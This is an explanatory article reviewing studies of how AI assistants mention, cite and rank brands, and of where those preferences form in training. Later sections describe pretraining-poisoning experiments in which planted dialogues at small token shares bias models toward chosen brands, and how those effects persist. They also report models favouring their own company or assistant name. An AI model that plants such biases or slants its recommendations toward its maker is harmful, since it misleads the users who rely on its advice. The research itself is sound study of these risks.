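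The answers also span several months, during which Aiso's GPT data changed from GPT-5 nano to GPT-5.4. In answers with neither a citation nor a search for the brand's name, the mention rate was 1.8% with GPT-5 nano and 6.3% with GPT-5.4. If the new model also cited the customer's site more often, mentions and citations could both increase for a question without one causing the other. News about the brand or new reviews on other websites could have the same effect.

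Tannenbaum calls the model predictive rather than causal and proposes experiments that change one thing at a time. For instance, a company could get a review published on another site without changing its own pages. His clients' data is confidential, so outsiders can't refit the model, and his company benefits if customers believe that citations are worth tracking. But the pattern is large and appears on both assistants. It also held when he restricted the analysis to hand-selected questions.

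### Mentions without a citation

Assistants often name a brand without citing its website. Based on the counts in the table above, 33% of GPT's mentions of the customers and 20% of Gemini's came in answers that didn't cite the customer's own site. Many of these mentions could come from third-party pages.

A smaller test by Tannenbaum gives better evidence of the role of memory. Tannenbaum asked ChatGPT 16 questions that parents might have, ten times each, with search on. ChatGPT named the customer's strongest competitor in 74 of the 160 answers but cited that competitor's pages only seven times. A dashboard like OpenAI's, which counts references to a company's website, would show only a small part of this competitor's presence.

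ChatGPT cited no sources in any of the 40 runs of four questions. The strongest competitor appeared in 30 of these answers and a second competitor in 28, while the customer appeared in none. The two names probably came from the model's training data, although ChatGPT could have searched without showing its sources. For another question, about high-performance athletes, ChatGPT never named the customer in ten runs, even though the customer had a dedicated page in Bing's top 30 results.

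### A steady average with large changes for single brands

The results from Milan and from Aiso can both be right. The popularity slope would stay the same if search helped some famous brands and hurt others, as long as the gains and losses balanced out. The same goes for small brands. In this invented example, two brands have 100,000 Google searches a month and two have 1,000:

| Brand | Monthly Google searches | Mention rate, search off | Mention rate, search on |
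|---|---|---|---|
| Tarn | 100,000 | 60% | 20% |
| Velmo | 100,000 | 20% | 60% |
| Orrick | 1,000 | 20% | 0% |
| Dustley | 1,000 | 0% | 20% |

The popular pair averages 40% and the unpopular pair 10%, whether search is on or off. The popular brands are two tenfold steps ahead in popularity, so the slope is 15 points per step in both conditions. But with search on, Velmo's mention rate triples and Orrick is no longer mentioned. An auditor who looked only at the slope would conclude that search made no difference.

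How much search matters to a brand probably also depends on how well the model knows the brand's market. *What Drives AI Citations?* gave each brand a fixed score and tested how often the scores predicted which of two brands ChatGPT's model would rank higher. Guessing would be right for 50% of pairs. For large internet providers, the scores were right for 75% of pairs when the model answered from memory and 76% when it used search. For small software vendors, they were right for 64% from memory and about 80% with search, so the model ranked these vendors less consistently without search.

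The same study found that when ChatGPT cited a third-party page that named one of these vendors, its odds of naming that vendor were about 40 times as high, compared with about four times as high for the internet providers. As with Aiso's figures, some of this may be because the assistant cites pages about brands it was going to name anyway. Still, it would be reasonable for a little-known company to care more about reviews than a famous one does.

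This is compatible with the flat slope in the Milan audit, which covers only brands that an assistant named at least five times. Search may bring a few obscure companies into that group while leaving most others out of the answers. Search can also return more pages about famous brands, as it did for insurers on Perplexity.

To learn how search affects mentions of its own brand, a company has to run its questions with search on and off on the same day. If its mention rate is near 30%, the difference between the two conditions has a margin of error of about 13 points with 100 independent answers in each, and about 6 points with 400. The company should also record whether the assistant actually searched, because Gemini may answer from memory even with search on. Even if the difference is clear, the company can't tell from it whether the assistant responded to the brand's name or to what the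 pages said about its products. Finding that out requires controlling the pages, as Monaco and colleagues did in a second experiment.

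## Experiments that swap the brand name or rewrite the page

Records of an assistant's answers can't show whether it favours a brand for its name or for its products, because brands often become famous by selling good products. An auditor could limit the comparison to brands with the same prices and test scores, but would still miss any difference nobody had recorded.

Researchers can hold the product fixed by replacing the names on a product page and leaving every other word alone. If an assistant then ranks the page lower on average, the product can't be the reason. Researchers who study hiring discrimination use the same method when they send employers identical CVs under different names.

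### Five pages, one of them renamed

Monaco and colleagues took 24 of the 80 shopping questions from their audit, six per sector, and collected five product pages for each from the brands' websites. They gave each question with its pages to GPT, Gemini, Perplexity and DeepSeek with search off. Each model had to answer the question using the pages, then rank all five.

The researchers changed only one of the five pages, choosing the one whose average rank in a trial run was closest to 3 so that it could move up or down. They replaced its brand, product name, technology names and web address with placeholders, which they filled in five ways. For the question about running shoes, the page came from ASICS. The table shows the names that replaced ASICS and the average rank of each version across all 24 questions.

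| Names on the page | Brand in the running-shoe question | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| True brand, true product | ASICS | 3.21 |
| True brand, invented product | ASICS | 3.35 |
| Better-known brand, invented product | Nike | 3.41 |
| Less-known brand, invented product | Mizuno | 3.46 |
| Invented brand, invented product | Kervino | 3.65 |

Each version had four texts, the original and three rewrites. The models saw the five pages in ten orders, twice each, so every page appeared equally often in every position. This gave 24 questions × 5 sets of names × 4 texts × 20 runs × 4 models, or 38,400 rankings. In 15 of the questions, both of the other real brands sold a similar product with its own name, such as Nike's Pegasus 41. The researchers used those names for another 9,600 rankings.

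Balancing the order was necessary because position alone affected rank. The changing page had an average rank of 3.27 when it came first and 3.54 when it came last.

### What the names were worth

The page ranked an average of 0.44 positions higher under its true brand and product names than under invented ones (95% interval 0.23 to 0.69). Moving up one place in 44% of rankings and not moving in the rest would give the same average. The true product name accounts for 0.14 of the gain and the true brand name for 0.30.

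All four models ranked brands higher under their true names, by between 0.24 positions on DeepSeek and 0.57 on GPT. The gain was positive in every sector, but three questions had gains of more than 1.3 positions with the original text, so the average is a poor guide to the gain for any one brand.

Being more famous made no clear difference. The page ranked only 0.05 positions higher under the better-known brand than under the less-known one (interval −0.11 to 0.22), even though the better-known brand typically had about 240 times as many Google searches. But the page ranked 0.19 positions higher under the less-known brand than under the invented one. Using the two brands' real product names didn't change this pattern.

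The models may therefore respond mostly to whether a name is familiar at all. Less-known brands such as Mizuno are not obscure, and the researchers used only brands that an assistant had mentioned in the audit. Google searches are also an imperfect measure of how familiar a brand is to a model. The models rated the better-known brand as better known than the page's true brand in only 14 of the 24 questions. On those questions, the better-known brand's advantage over the less-known one was 0.15 positions, which was still not statistically significant.

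This result is compatible with the popularity bias in deployed assistants, because every brand in the experiment was already on the list. When someone asks an open question, the assistant has to come up with brand names or search for them, and fame can help a brand at that stage.

Monaco and colleagues regard equal rank for equal content as the fair outcome, which would make the gain unfair. But a careful person might also prefer a familiar insurer to an unknown one with the same policy, because the policy's text doesn't show whether the company pays its claims.

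### Could the models recognise the page anyway?

Removing the names may not hide the brand, because a distinctive formula or feature can give it away. If a model recognises a serum from The Ordinary under the invented name Ilvessa, it may still treat the serum as The Ordinary's, and the experiment would then underestimate the value of the name. The model might instead rank the page lower because the invented name looks wrong, which would inflate the estimate.

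To check this, the researchers showed each model the pages with all names replaced and asked which real brand each page came from. The models were right 38% of the time. They never recognised four of the pages, and always recognised the two from The Ordinary. The recognition rate was probably no higher in the experiment itself, where nobody asked the models to guess. None of the ranking answers mentioned the original brand when the page carried another name.

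The overall gain from the true names was almost unrelated to how often the models recognised the page (a correlation of 0.10). This is reassuring but weak evidence, because with 24 questions the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.5.

The evidence for a gain from the product name looks weaker. The gain was 0.24 positions on the 13 pages that the models recognised most often and 0.03 on the other 11. Some of it may arise because the models detect that a familiar product has the wrong name, which wouldn't happen with a really new product.

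### A name can also hurt

Some names lower a product's rank, even though the average effect is a gain. *What Drives AI Citations?* includes a similar experiment with 60 sets of five products, each described in a profile of the same length and an excerpt from another website. The researchers showed or hid the brand names and recorded how often each product made the model's top three. With ChatGPT's model, showing the names changed these rates about twice as much as repeating an identical prompt did. The rate for Spectrum, a cable company, fell by 33 percentage points when its name appeared, while Google Fiber's rose by 12. Many of the questions were about fiber internet, so the model may have been using what it had learned about the two companies.

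In a further test, the researchers assigned brand names to the profiles at random and told the model that the names carried no information. The same profile still reached the top three in 80% of answers under one name and 39% under another, which makes the name's effect harder to defend as useful knowledge. The experiment used two small models, GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and the effect was less than half as large on Gemini.

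### When every specification is the same

Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, found what looks like a far stronger preference for known brands. They gave GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash lists of ten skincare products, one from a real brand such as CeraVe and nine from invented brands. All ten had the same price, rating, number of reviews and ingredients. The models picked the real brand in all 670 valid trials, compared with the 10% expected from random choice. They also picked the real brand in every valid trial of a smaller test with Anker cables and Duracell batteries.

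A 100% win rate shows that a preference is consistent, but not that it is strong, because even a slight preference can decide every choice when only the name differs. The real product pages in the Milan experiment differed in many ways, so other differences could outweigh a preference for a name.

Whether a model recognizes a brand again seems to matter more than how famous the brand is. When Chu and Hou asked the models in Chinese for their top five sunscreen brands, EltaMD appeared in at most 20% of the lists. It still beat the nine invented brands every time, in both Chinese and English.

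They then put a real product next to an invented one and gradually improved the invented one. With equal specifications, the invented product won about 4–6% of the time. The smallest improvement they tested raised this to 64–80%, depending on whether they changed the rating, price, reviews or ingredients. They estimate that an extra 0.075 stars would let it win half the time. They got this figure by drawing a straight line between the results for equal ratings and for the smallest gap they tested, about 0.1 stars.

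It also averages over models that behaved very differently. With the smallest rating advantage, the invented product won 92% of the time on GPT but only 22% on Claude. As the rating advantage grew, its win rate on Claude levelled off at 42.5%.

Chu and Hou calculate that brand explains 1.2% of the variation in rankings, against 82.4% for product quality. These percentages depend on how far apart in quality the researchers set the good and bad products. Among products of medium quality, a real brand had an average rank of 1.5 out of ten and an invented brand had 5.6, a gap that would matter a great deal to a new company.

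### When marketing language beat the known brand

In another experiment, Chu and Hou kept the specifications equal and added a line of marketing to the invented product only. The invented product won 73% of the comparisons when the line appealed to authority and 51% when it claimed popularity. It won only 10–13% when the line mentioned limited stock, compared the product with pricier ones or warned about skin damage.

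The wording of the appeal to authority mattered a great deal. The table shows how often the invented product won with each version.

| What the added text claimed | Claude | GPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists had some input | 13.8% | 15.0% | 11.7% |
| Dermatologists helped develop it, and a peer-reviewed trial with 120 participants showed that it works | 55.0% | 68.8% | 99.3% |
| A Stanford lab, a journal article, an award and the approval of 97% of dermatologists | 8.8% | 92.5% | 100% |

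Monaco and colleagues found almost no benefit from rewriting the page. One rewrite put the decisive facts first under short headings, another made the text more fluent, and a third made it sound more authoritative. Together they raised the page by 0.02 positions on average, and the interval rules out a gain above 0.05. The gain was also 0.02 when the page carried an invented brand name, so rewriting wouldn't have made up for an unfamiliar name.

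They suggest that the two studies differ because the skincare texts contained unverified or fabricated claims, while their own rewrites had to keep every fact. GPT-5.5 wrote the rewrites, and DeepSeek checked that they neither added nor removed facts.

The table above gives this explanation some support. A vague mention of dermatologists did little, whereas adding a clinical trial turned a product that nearly always lost into one that usually won. But none of the skincare texts changed the tone without adding a claim, so the experiment can't show the effect of tone alone. The claim about limited stock was made up, as the trial was, but it hardly helped. The models seem to respond to new information that looks like evidence of quality. A genuine trial described in the same words should work just as well, since the models couldn't check whether the trial was real.

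The designs differ in other ways that could matter as much. Two otherwise identical products are nearly tied, so one sentence can decide between them, but the same sentence might make little difference among five full pages about different products. Chu and Hou also told the models to choose by description, price, rating and number of reviews, which directed the models to the text containing the claim. Neither study ran a better test, which would add an invented trial to one of the Milan pages and rewrite a skincare description without adding any facts.

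The advantage also depended on other brands not making the same claim. When Chu and Hou returned to lists of ten products and gave the text about the trial to one invented brand, the models chose the real brand only 20% of the time. When all nine invented brands had the text, the models chose the real brand 94% of the time. But an invented brand without the text never won in the 1,414 trials where others had it. Each company would therefore have a reason to add such claims, even though they stop helping once everyone has them.

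### The original GEO gains and later tests

Many of the hopes for rewriting pages come from the original GEO paper, in which Aggarwal and colleagues reported gains of up to 40% in their own test system and up to 37% on Perplexity. The methods they highlighted added citations, quotations or statistics, so they changed a page's content as well as its style. The Milan rewrites used two of the paper's milder methods, improving fluency and adopting an authoritative style. Their near-zero result therefore doesn't show whether the methods that did best in the GEO paper work.

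*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) retested those methods on more than 1,900 queries about products, news, debates and general topics. It measured whether a rewritten page moved up in the order in which the model cited its sources. It found that only 3 of 54 combinations of method and subject gave a significant improvement with GPT-4o-mini, and none did with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest gain, 0.36 places for retail products, came from putting a summary at the top of the page. Adding quotations or citations had no measurable effect. Adding statistics lowered pages by an average of 0.53 places for general web questions and 0.80 for debates.

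Puerto and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the measure. Aggarwal and colleagues used a page's share of the answer's text, which can grow if the page offers more to quote, even when the model doesn't rank the page any higher. This explanation is convincing, particularly for quotations. The original gains may therefore be real for a publisher who wants an assistant to use more of an article, but matter little to a company that wants its vacuum recommended first.

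These results also count against a simple version of the Milan explanation, because adding material to a product description usually had no effect. The clinical trial claim in the skincare test was more specific, and the products in that test were otherwise tied.

The order of the pages in the input mattered much more in this benchmark. Moving a retail product to the top raised it by 2.77 places in the answer. But the benchmark used GPT-4o-mini, an old model, and newer models vary in how much order affects them. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, ChatGPT's model cited the same source in 60% of answers when it came first and 43% when it came last, while Gemini's model cited it equally often in either position.

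### From a forced ranking to an open question

In all these experiments, the researchers chose which products or pages the model would read. With live search, rewriting a page could also help an assistant find it, even if the rewrite doesn't affect how the assistant uses the page after that. *What Drives AI Citations?* compared pages on the same website and found that retrieval explained 32% of the variation in how often ChatGPT cited them, while the pages' features explained 2.8%.

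Pages whose title or best paragraph closely matched the questions people asked received more citations, about 14–16% more for each standard deviation of improvement in the match. Among pages of the same website, those with a block of frequently asked questions had no such advantage. They appeared to get 18% more citations in a comparison across websites because popular websites use these blocks more often. These findings are correlations, so an experiment is needed to confirm that matching the questions increases citations.

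Retrieval can also cancel the advantage of a known name. Chu and Hou built a small search system that passed on only the five product descriptions closest in meaning to the shopper's request. Without added marketing, the real brand never made the top five, so the model never recommended it. When the system passed on all ten, the model chose the real brand every time. Commercial search systems use many more signals, so this result shows only that a model's preference for a name can't help a page the model doesn't receive.

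The forced ranking is another reason not to read the 0.44 positions as a change in mention rate. Suppose an assistant names only its top three vacuums. If an unfamiliar name pushes a product from third to fourth place in 44% of answers, its mention rate falls by 44 percentage points. A drop from fourth to fifth in the same share of answers wouldn't change the rate.

An invented brand is also an imperfect substitute for a new company, which may soon have reviews and press coverage for an assistant to find. Monaco and colleagues propose testing real brands founded after a model's training data ends, with search turned on. This could show whether web pages make up for the name's absence from the training data.

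## Training experiments: where brand preferences form and how planted text shifts them

If a model ranks the same page higher under the name ASICS than under Kervino, it must have learned something about ASICS in training. Training usually has three main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large collection of text, much of it from the web. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers to users' requests. In preference optimization, it is trained on pairs of answers to the same request, with one marked as better, and learns to make answers like the better one more likely. Some developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and is rewarded for good ones.

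Researchers can find out where ordinary brand preferences form by comparing copies of one model saved after each training stage. They can also test whether somebody could plant a preference by training small models on text that praises one brand and comparing them with models trained without that text.

### Naming a brand and picking one

Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked 102 models about 42 kinds of product and service between 30 September and 10 October 2026. He asked each question in four ways. For running shoes, he told the models in three versions to name, choose or recommend a brand, and to reply with the name only. The fourth version was a short conversation in which he asked for a recommendation and then "Which one would you pick?"

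| What the models had to do | Answers that match the brand the model itself usually names | Categories (out of 42) where the models' most common brand changed |
|---|---|---|
| Name a brand | 89% | – |
| Choose a brand | 73% | 6 |
| Recommend a brand | 57% | 16 |
| Recommend brands, then pick one | 31% | 26 |

The models most often answered Nike when they had to name a running shoe brand and Brooks when they had to pick one. The most common answer also changed from Chrome to Firefox, from Delta to Singapore Airlines and from Walmart to Aldi. Parikh describes the named brands as market leaders and the picked ones as mostly smaller brands with a specialist following. For credit cards, the answer changed from Visa, which runs a payment network, to Chase, which issues cards, so the models may have been answering a slightly different question rather than expressing a different preference.

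This is compatible with the popularity bias in the Milan audit, because a model can recommend a brand other than the market leader and still name well-known brands far more often than little-known ones. Brooks and Singapore Airlines are both well known.

The market leaders also still appeared in the answers. The brand that a model usually named was in 83% of its recommendation lists, but was its final pick only 31% of the time. Nike could have a high mention rate even if the model recommended Brooks to most shoppers who asked for a single pick.

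In Parikh's test of 14 models, rewording the request for a recommendation left the most common brand unchanged in 34 to 36 of 39 categories. Jack and colleagues found much larger effects of wording, but they compared whole lists from single answers, while Parikh looked only at the top brand across many models. Dropping the instruction to reply with one name changed the most common brand more often than rewording did, in 31% of categories.

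The questions were very short and didn't include a budget, use or location. Parikh also gave every model equal weight, regardless of how many people use it, so the most common brand in his results isn't necessarily the one that most shoppers see.

Nearly all of these answers came from model memory. As a check, Parikh gave Claude Opus 5.5 access to web search and repeated the two-step question in all 42 categories, but it never searched. It moved away from the usual named brand in 25 of the 26 categories where the 102 models had done so, and kept the same brand in 14 of the other 16. But the check covered only one assistant, and ChatGPT searched for most commercial questions in the studies by Tannenbaum and cloro. A request for a waterproof running shoe under £100 might well have led Claude to search too.

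### The stage at which the pick changes

Parikh used three open models, OLMo 3 7B, Tulu 3 8B and OLMo 3.1 32B, to look for the point where the pick changes. The last number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. He took the 26 categories in which the picked brand differed from the named one. For each, he gave the model a list containing both brands and a third one, asked which it would pick, and started its reply with "I'd pick". He then recorded the probability the model gave each brand as the next words. He ran the list in two orders because models fresh from pretraining tend to favour whichever brand comes first.

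The table shows how much of the probability went to the picked brand, such as Brooks, when it was compared with the named brand, such as Nike.

| Model | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | Change at preference optimization (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 58% | 52% | +24 points (16 to 33) |
| Tulu 3 8B | 54% | 58% | +11 points (6 to 16) |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 63% | 57% | +16 points (7 to 25) |

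Reinforcement learning kept the shares roughly the same. A fourth model, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, rose from 58% after pretraining to 79% in its final version, but its developer released no copies from the stages in between.

All three models already leaned slightly towards the picked brand after pretraining. A model at this stage can't reliably answer questions, so Parikh gave Tulu sentences to finish. It completed "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20 runs, and "A well-known web browser is" with Chrome in 10. People who write recommendations online may often favour something other than the obvious choice, and a model could learn this from their text.

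The training stage at which brand preferences form is less certain for OLMo 3 7B. When Parikh had this model write out its picks instead of reading its probabilities, the picks hardly changed until reinforcement learning.

### A preference that nobody wrote down

Parikh found almost no answers in OLMo 3's preference data that favoured the picked brand over the market leader, such as Brooks over Nike. He searched 260,000 pairs of answers for requests that mentioned one of the 26 categories together with a word such as "recommend" or "best". The picked brand was named first in three of the better answers and one of the worse answers. OLMo's fine-tuning data had a few more examples, but they favoured the market leaders by 43 to 8.

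The same shift occurred outside brands. When asked to choose a sauce, OLMo 3 7B gave pesto a 5% chance after pretraining, 27% after supervised fine-tuning and 67% after preference optimization, while ketchup fell from 72% to 6%. The model seems to have learned to give less obvious answers in general, which also affected its choice of brands. Across all 42 categories, preference optimization tended to raise the chances of brands that had been less obvious to the model, though the correlations were weak (−0.14 to −0.23).

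Parikh suspects the habit comes from other AI models, because developers often use them to decide which answer in a pair is better. GPT-4o rated the answers for Tulu. In categories where GPT-4o recommended a different brand from Tulu's early favourite, preference optimization moved Tulu 8 points towards GPT-4o's brand (interval 2 to 14), but Parikh had to use a newer version of GPT-4o than the one that rated the data. In a similar test on the two OLMo models, using the model that had supplied half of their preferred answers, the changes were −4 and +3 points, neither clearly different from zero.

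The cause is therefore unproven. A better test would train the same model twice, with a different judge rating the same pairs each time, and see whether the model's picks change with the judge. The three open models also come from one laboratory and share much of their training recipe, so other companies' models may have developed the same preference differently. Parikh used Claude Opus 5.5 to help run the tests, build the analysis and draft the paper, although Claude models are among those tested. Since the training data and the saved copies of the models are public, other researchers can check the main result.

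An auditor who finds an unexpected favourite has only weak evidence of tampering. Dozens of models from competing companies picked Brooks, and ordinary training seems a more likely explanation than a campaign by Brooks.

### Models and their makers' products

Developers have an interest in what their models recommend. When Parikh asked models to recommend an AI assistant, Anthropic's models recommended Claude in 92% of their answers, compared with 15% for other companies' models. But he found no general tendency for models to favour their developer's other products. Google's models, for example, recommended Google search and Chrome less often than other companies' models did.

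An earlier result on computer code suggests the opposite. *The Invisible Hand* (2025) found that Gemini 1.5 Flash, a much older model, preferred Google's services in the programs it wrote, possibly because Google had included good examples of such code in the training data. Market share couldn't explain all the preferences in that study. Microsoft Azure had 23% of the cloud market but appeared in only 2% of the cloud-hosting code that seven models wrote.

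A model's preference for its own name may depend on whether it identifies the name as its own. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) had models match each word in lists of good and bad words with one of two AI names. On ChatGPT's public website, GPT-4o favoured GPT over Gemini for 98% of the words. Through the API, it did so for only 53%, close to chance. Adding one line telling the model that it was ChatGPT raised the figure to 94%, and a line telling it that it was Gemini lowered it to 0.2%.

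Attaching words to names is very different from recommending a product, but the result is a reason for caution when auditing through an API. Parikh also tested his models through an API, and some of them may favour their maker's assistant more strongly in the consumer app, where hidden instructions usually include the assistant's name.

Models can also favour their own company by criticising it more mildly. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI responded more favourably to their own company's controversies than to those of the others. The study found no such evidence for models from Alibaba, Meta or Google. On a scale where 1 would mean entirely favourable answers about the model's own company and entirely unfavourable ones about the rest,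 xAI's models scored 0.15. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes the result more credible, but the study doesn't show whether the companies intended the bias.

### Planted text that survives later training

A company or its agents could also try to create a preference by getting text that praises a brand into developers' pretraining data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration that this could work. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. In the altered versions, planted text made up 0.1% of the tokens.

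The planted text consisted of short dialogues in which a user compared two competitors and the assistant always favoured the same one, for example HP over Epson. The researchers used 50 pairs of products or companies and picked the favoured side of each pair at random, so a general tendency to prefer famous names can't explain the results. They wrote 50 questions for each pair, used 40 in training and kept 10 for testing. After pretraining, every model went through supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization on ordinary data.

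The altered models still favoured the chosen products more often than the clean models did. Zhang and colleagues call an effect persistent if they can still measure it after the later training stages, even if it has weakened. They tested smaller amounts of planted text, down to 0.0001%, only for an attack that makes a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase, so their finding that 0.001% can be enough doesn't apply to product preferences.

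### How two prepared answers become a score

The researchers wrote two answers to each test question, identical except that the names were swapped, and calculated which one the model was more likely to produce. They did this instead of asking the models which printer to buy and counting the answers.

Suppose the question is "Which brand makes quieter vacuums, Tarn or Velmo?" and the prepared answers are "Velmo makes quieter vacuums than Tarn" and "Tarn makes quieter vacuums than Velmo". The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its parts, each given the words before it. With invented numbers for a model without planted text:

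Velmo first: 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.016

Tarn first: 0.25 × 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.020

The three factors are the probabilities of the first name, the words in the middle and the second name. The Tarn sentence is more likely, so this question counts for Tarn. If planted text raises the chance of starting with "Velmo" from 0.20 to 0.30, the probability of the Velmo sentence rises to 0.024 and the question counts for Velmo. If two of ten test questions switch from Tarn to Velmo in this way, Velmo's score rises by 20 percentage points.

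This method suits small models, which often follow instructions poorly. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (2024) compared it with asking models directly which events were plausible. The probabilities gave consistent results across models, but the direct questions worked only for some. Longer answers normally have lower probabilities, and *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (2024) describes several ways to correct for length. Swapping two names in the same sentence largely avoids the problem.

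### A much smaller effect after fine-tuning

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, used the same kind of score with different amounts of planted text. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with planted text making up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. Each altered model was trained on text favouring one brand in a single pair: Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on data without planted text and tested them on 20 new comparisons per pair.

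The table gives the average score of the favoured company with no planted text and with 0.1%. A score of 50% means no preference.

| Parameters | Before fine-tuning, clean → planted | After fine-tuning, clean → planted |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 55.3% → 73.9% | 56.5% → 63.9% |
| 150 million | 53.2% → 73.3% | 55.1% → 60.6% |
| 260 million | 53.3% → 73.0% | 54.8% → 59.7% |
| 709 million | 52.1% → 72.9% | 53.5% → 54.4% |
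| 1.3 billion | 52.5% → 71.5% | 51.3% → 54.0% |

Before fine-tuning, the planted text raised the score by about 19 to 21 points at every model size. After fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of that gain and the largest kept less than 15%.

Smaller doses also worked before fine-tuning. In the largest model, 0.01% raised the score by 18.7 points and 0.001% by 11.2. After fine-tuning, the gains were 3.3 and 2.3 points, compared with 2.6 for 0.1%. A hundredfold increase in dose barely changed the gain, which suggests that the planted text wasn't its main cause. With only 60 test comparisons in all, gains of 2 or 3 points could easily be noise, although they were positive at every dose and model size. But when the planted text had no labels marking it as a question and answer, the largest model scored 0.3 points below the clean model after fine-tuning.

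The doses were larger than the percentages suggest. The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so a 0.1% dose was about 52 million tokens. Each experiment used only 40 different planted texts. If each text was about 50 tokens long, it appeared in training roughly 26,000 times at 0.1% and about 260 times at 0.001%.

The number of times each planted text is repeated may matter more than the planted texts' share of the training data. At a share of 0.01%, the smallest model was trained on each text about 130 times and gained 9.5 points before fine-tuning. At 0.001%, the largest model was trained on each text about 260 times and gained a similar 11.2 points.

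The effect of planted text may also depend on how much opposing text the training data contains. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued pretraining existing models on a mixture of true and false statements about the same facts, such as whether a cheetah or a tiger is the fastest animal. The models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time when 10% of the statements were false, 27–33% of the time when half were, and more than 55% of the time when at least 90% were. Opinions about brands may behave differently from facts, but planted text would probably shift a model's preferences less for a brand that many people already write about than for one that hardly anyone mentions.

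It is unclear why Graf and colleagues found so little effect left after fine-tuning, while Zhang and colleagues still found one after preference optimization in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The two teams used different fine-tuning data and different amounts of training. Graf and colleagues also tested each model in the same format as its planted text before fine-tuning, but in the model's own chat format afterwards. Some of the drop may therefore come from the change of format, and someone looking for a planted preference in one format could miss one that remains in another.

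They also stopped before preference optimization, the stage that changed the brand picks in Parikh's data. That stage could weaken or strengthen what remains of a planted preference.

### From a comparison to an open question

Most shoppers don't ask a model to choose between two brands they name, such as Boeing and Airbus. In an open question, a brand competes with every other brand the model might name. The same change inside the model can affect answers to these two kinds of question very differently.

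Suppose an assistant names one vacuum brand per answer, and planted text doubles Velmo's weight relative to every other brand. If Velmo and Tarn each started with 3% of the answers, Velmo's share rises to 6 parts out of 103, or 5.8%. If the assistant chooses only between Velmo and Tarn, Velmo's share is 6 parts out of 9, or 67%. The second row of the table repeats the calculation for the case where Velmo is already a favourite.

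| Starting chance in open answers | Velmo against Tarn only | Velmo in open answers |
|---|---|---|
| Velmo 3%, Tarn 3% | 50% → 67% | 3% → 5.8% |
| Velmo 40%, Tarn 2% | 95% → 98% | 40% → 57% |

For the little-known Velmo, the comparison moves by 17 points and the open answers by less than 3, whereas for the favourite the open answers move more than the comparison. The two pretraining studies count only which of two answers is more likely, so a tiny change in probability can reverse a close comparison, while a large change may leave a lopsided one the same.

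The prepared answers may also be ones that the model would almost never write. In the example above, the two sentences had a combined probability of at most 4.4%, which leaves over 95% for other replies, such as "It depends on the model". *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more extreme case, in which models saw a multiple-choice question and had to forecast, as a number from 10 to 90, how many readers in a hundred would answer it correctly. In 118 of 120 cases, Qwen3-4B was about to answer the question itself instead of giving a forecast, and the permitted numbers typically had a combined probability of less than one in a trillion. The scoring method still calculated a forecast from those probabilities. Across three Qwen3 models, such forecasts were no better than chance at separating correct from incorrect answers.

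Starting the model's reply with a few words of the forecast made the forecasts somewhat better. Parikh's "I'd pick" works the same way, since a brand name is likely to come next. Comparing answers can still be useful when their probabilities are low. In another of Guo and colleagues' tests, the words "True" and "False" also had almost no probability, but comparing them still predicted fairly well whether the model's answers to trivia questions were right. Neither pretraining study reports how likely its prepared answers were, so it is hard to judge how serious the problem is in those studies.

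The studies of planted brand text don't report how often models mention a brand when answering open questions. Zhang and colleagues include one written answer from a 7-billion-parameter model before fine-tuning, which recommends HP for high-volume printing, but the question named both HP and Epson.

Parikh comes closest to measuring both for ordinary brand preferences. He took recommendation lists that each model had written after supervised fine-tuning, then compared the probability of the picked brand with how often the model chose that brand in its written answers.

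| Model | Stage | Probability | Written picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | Supervised fine-tuning | 37% | 34% |
| OLMo 3 7B | Preference optimization | 51% | 36% |
| OLMo 3 7B | Reinforcement learning | 50% | 42% |
| Tulu 3 8B | Supervised fine-tuning | 42% | 38% |
| Tulu 3 8B | Preference optimization | 51% | 49% |
| Tulu 3 8B | Reinforcement learning | 51% | 55% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Supervised fine-tuning | 45% | 46% |
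| OLMo 3.1 32B | Preference optimization | 58% | 61% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Reinforcement learning | 58% | 61% |

For two of the models, the measures agree to within 4 points. For OLMo 3 7B, preference optimization raised the probability by 14 points but the written picks by only 2. *My Answer is C* (2024) found a similar mismatch in multiple-choice tests, where the probabilities for a model's first word often didn't match the answer it went on to write. Even Parikh's written picks came from a list that already contained both brands, so they don't show how often the model would name either one unprompted.

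Getting a model to bring up planted information unprompted can be difficult. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) trained models on about 4,600 artificial documents per belief, none of them about brands. In early experiments, the models reliably gave the planted belief when asked about it directly, but it often didn't show up in other tasks. The researchers had to change the training recipe to make the belief come up more readily. Similarly, a model trained on comparisons that favour HP over Epson might favour HP when asked about the two, but be no more likely to mention HP when someone asks for a printer.

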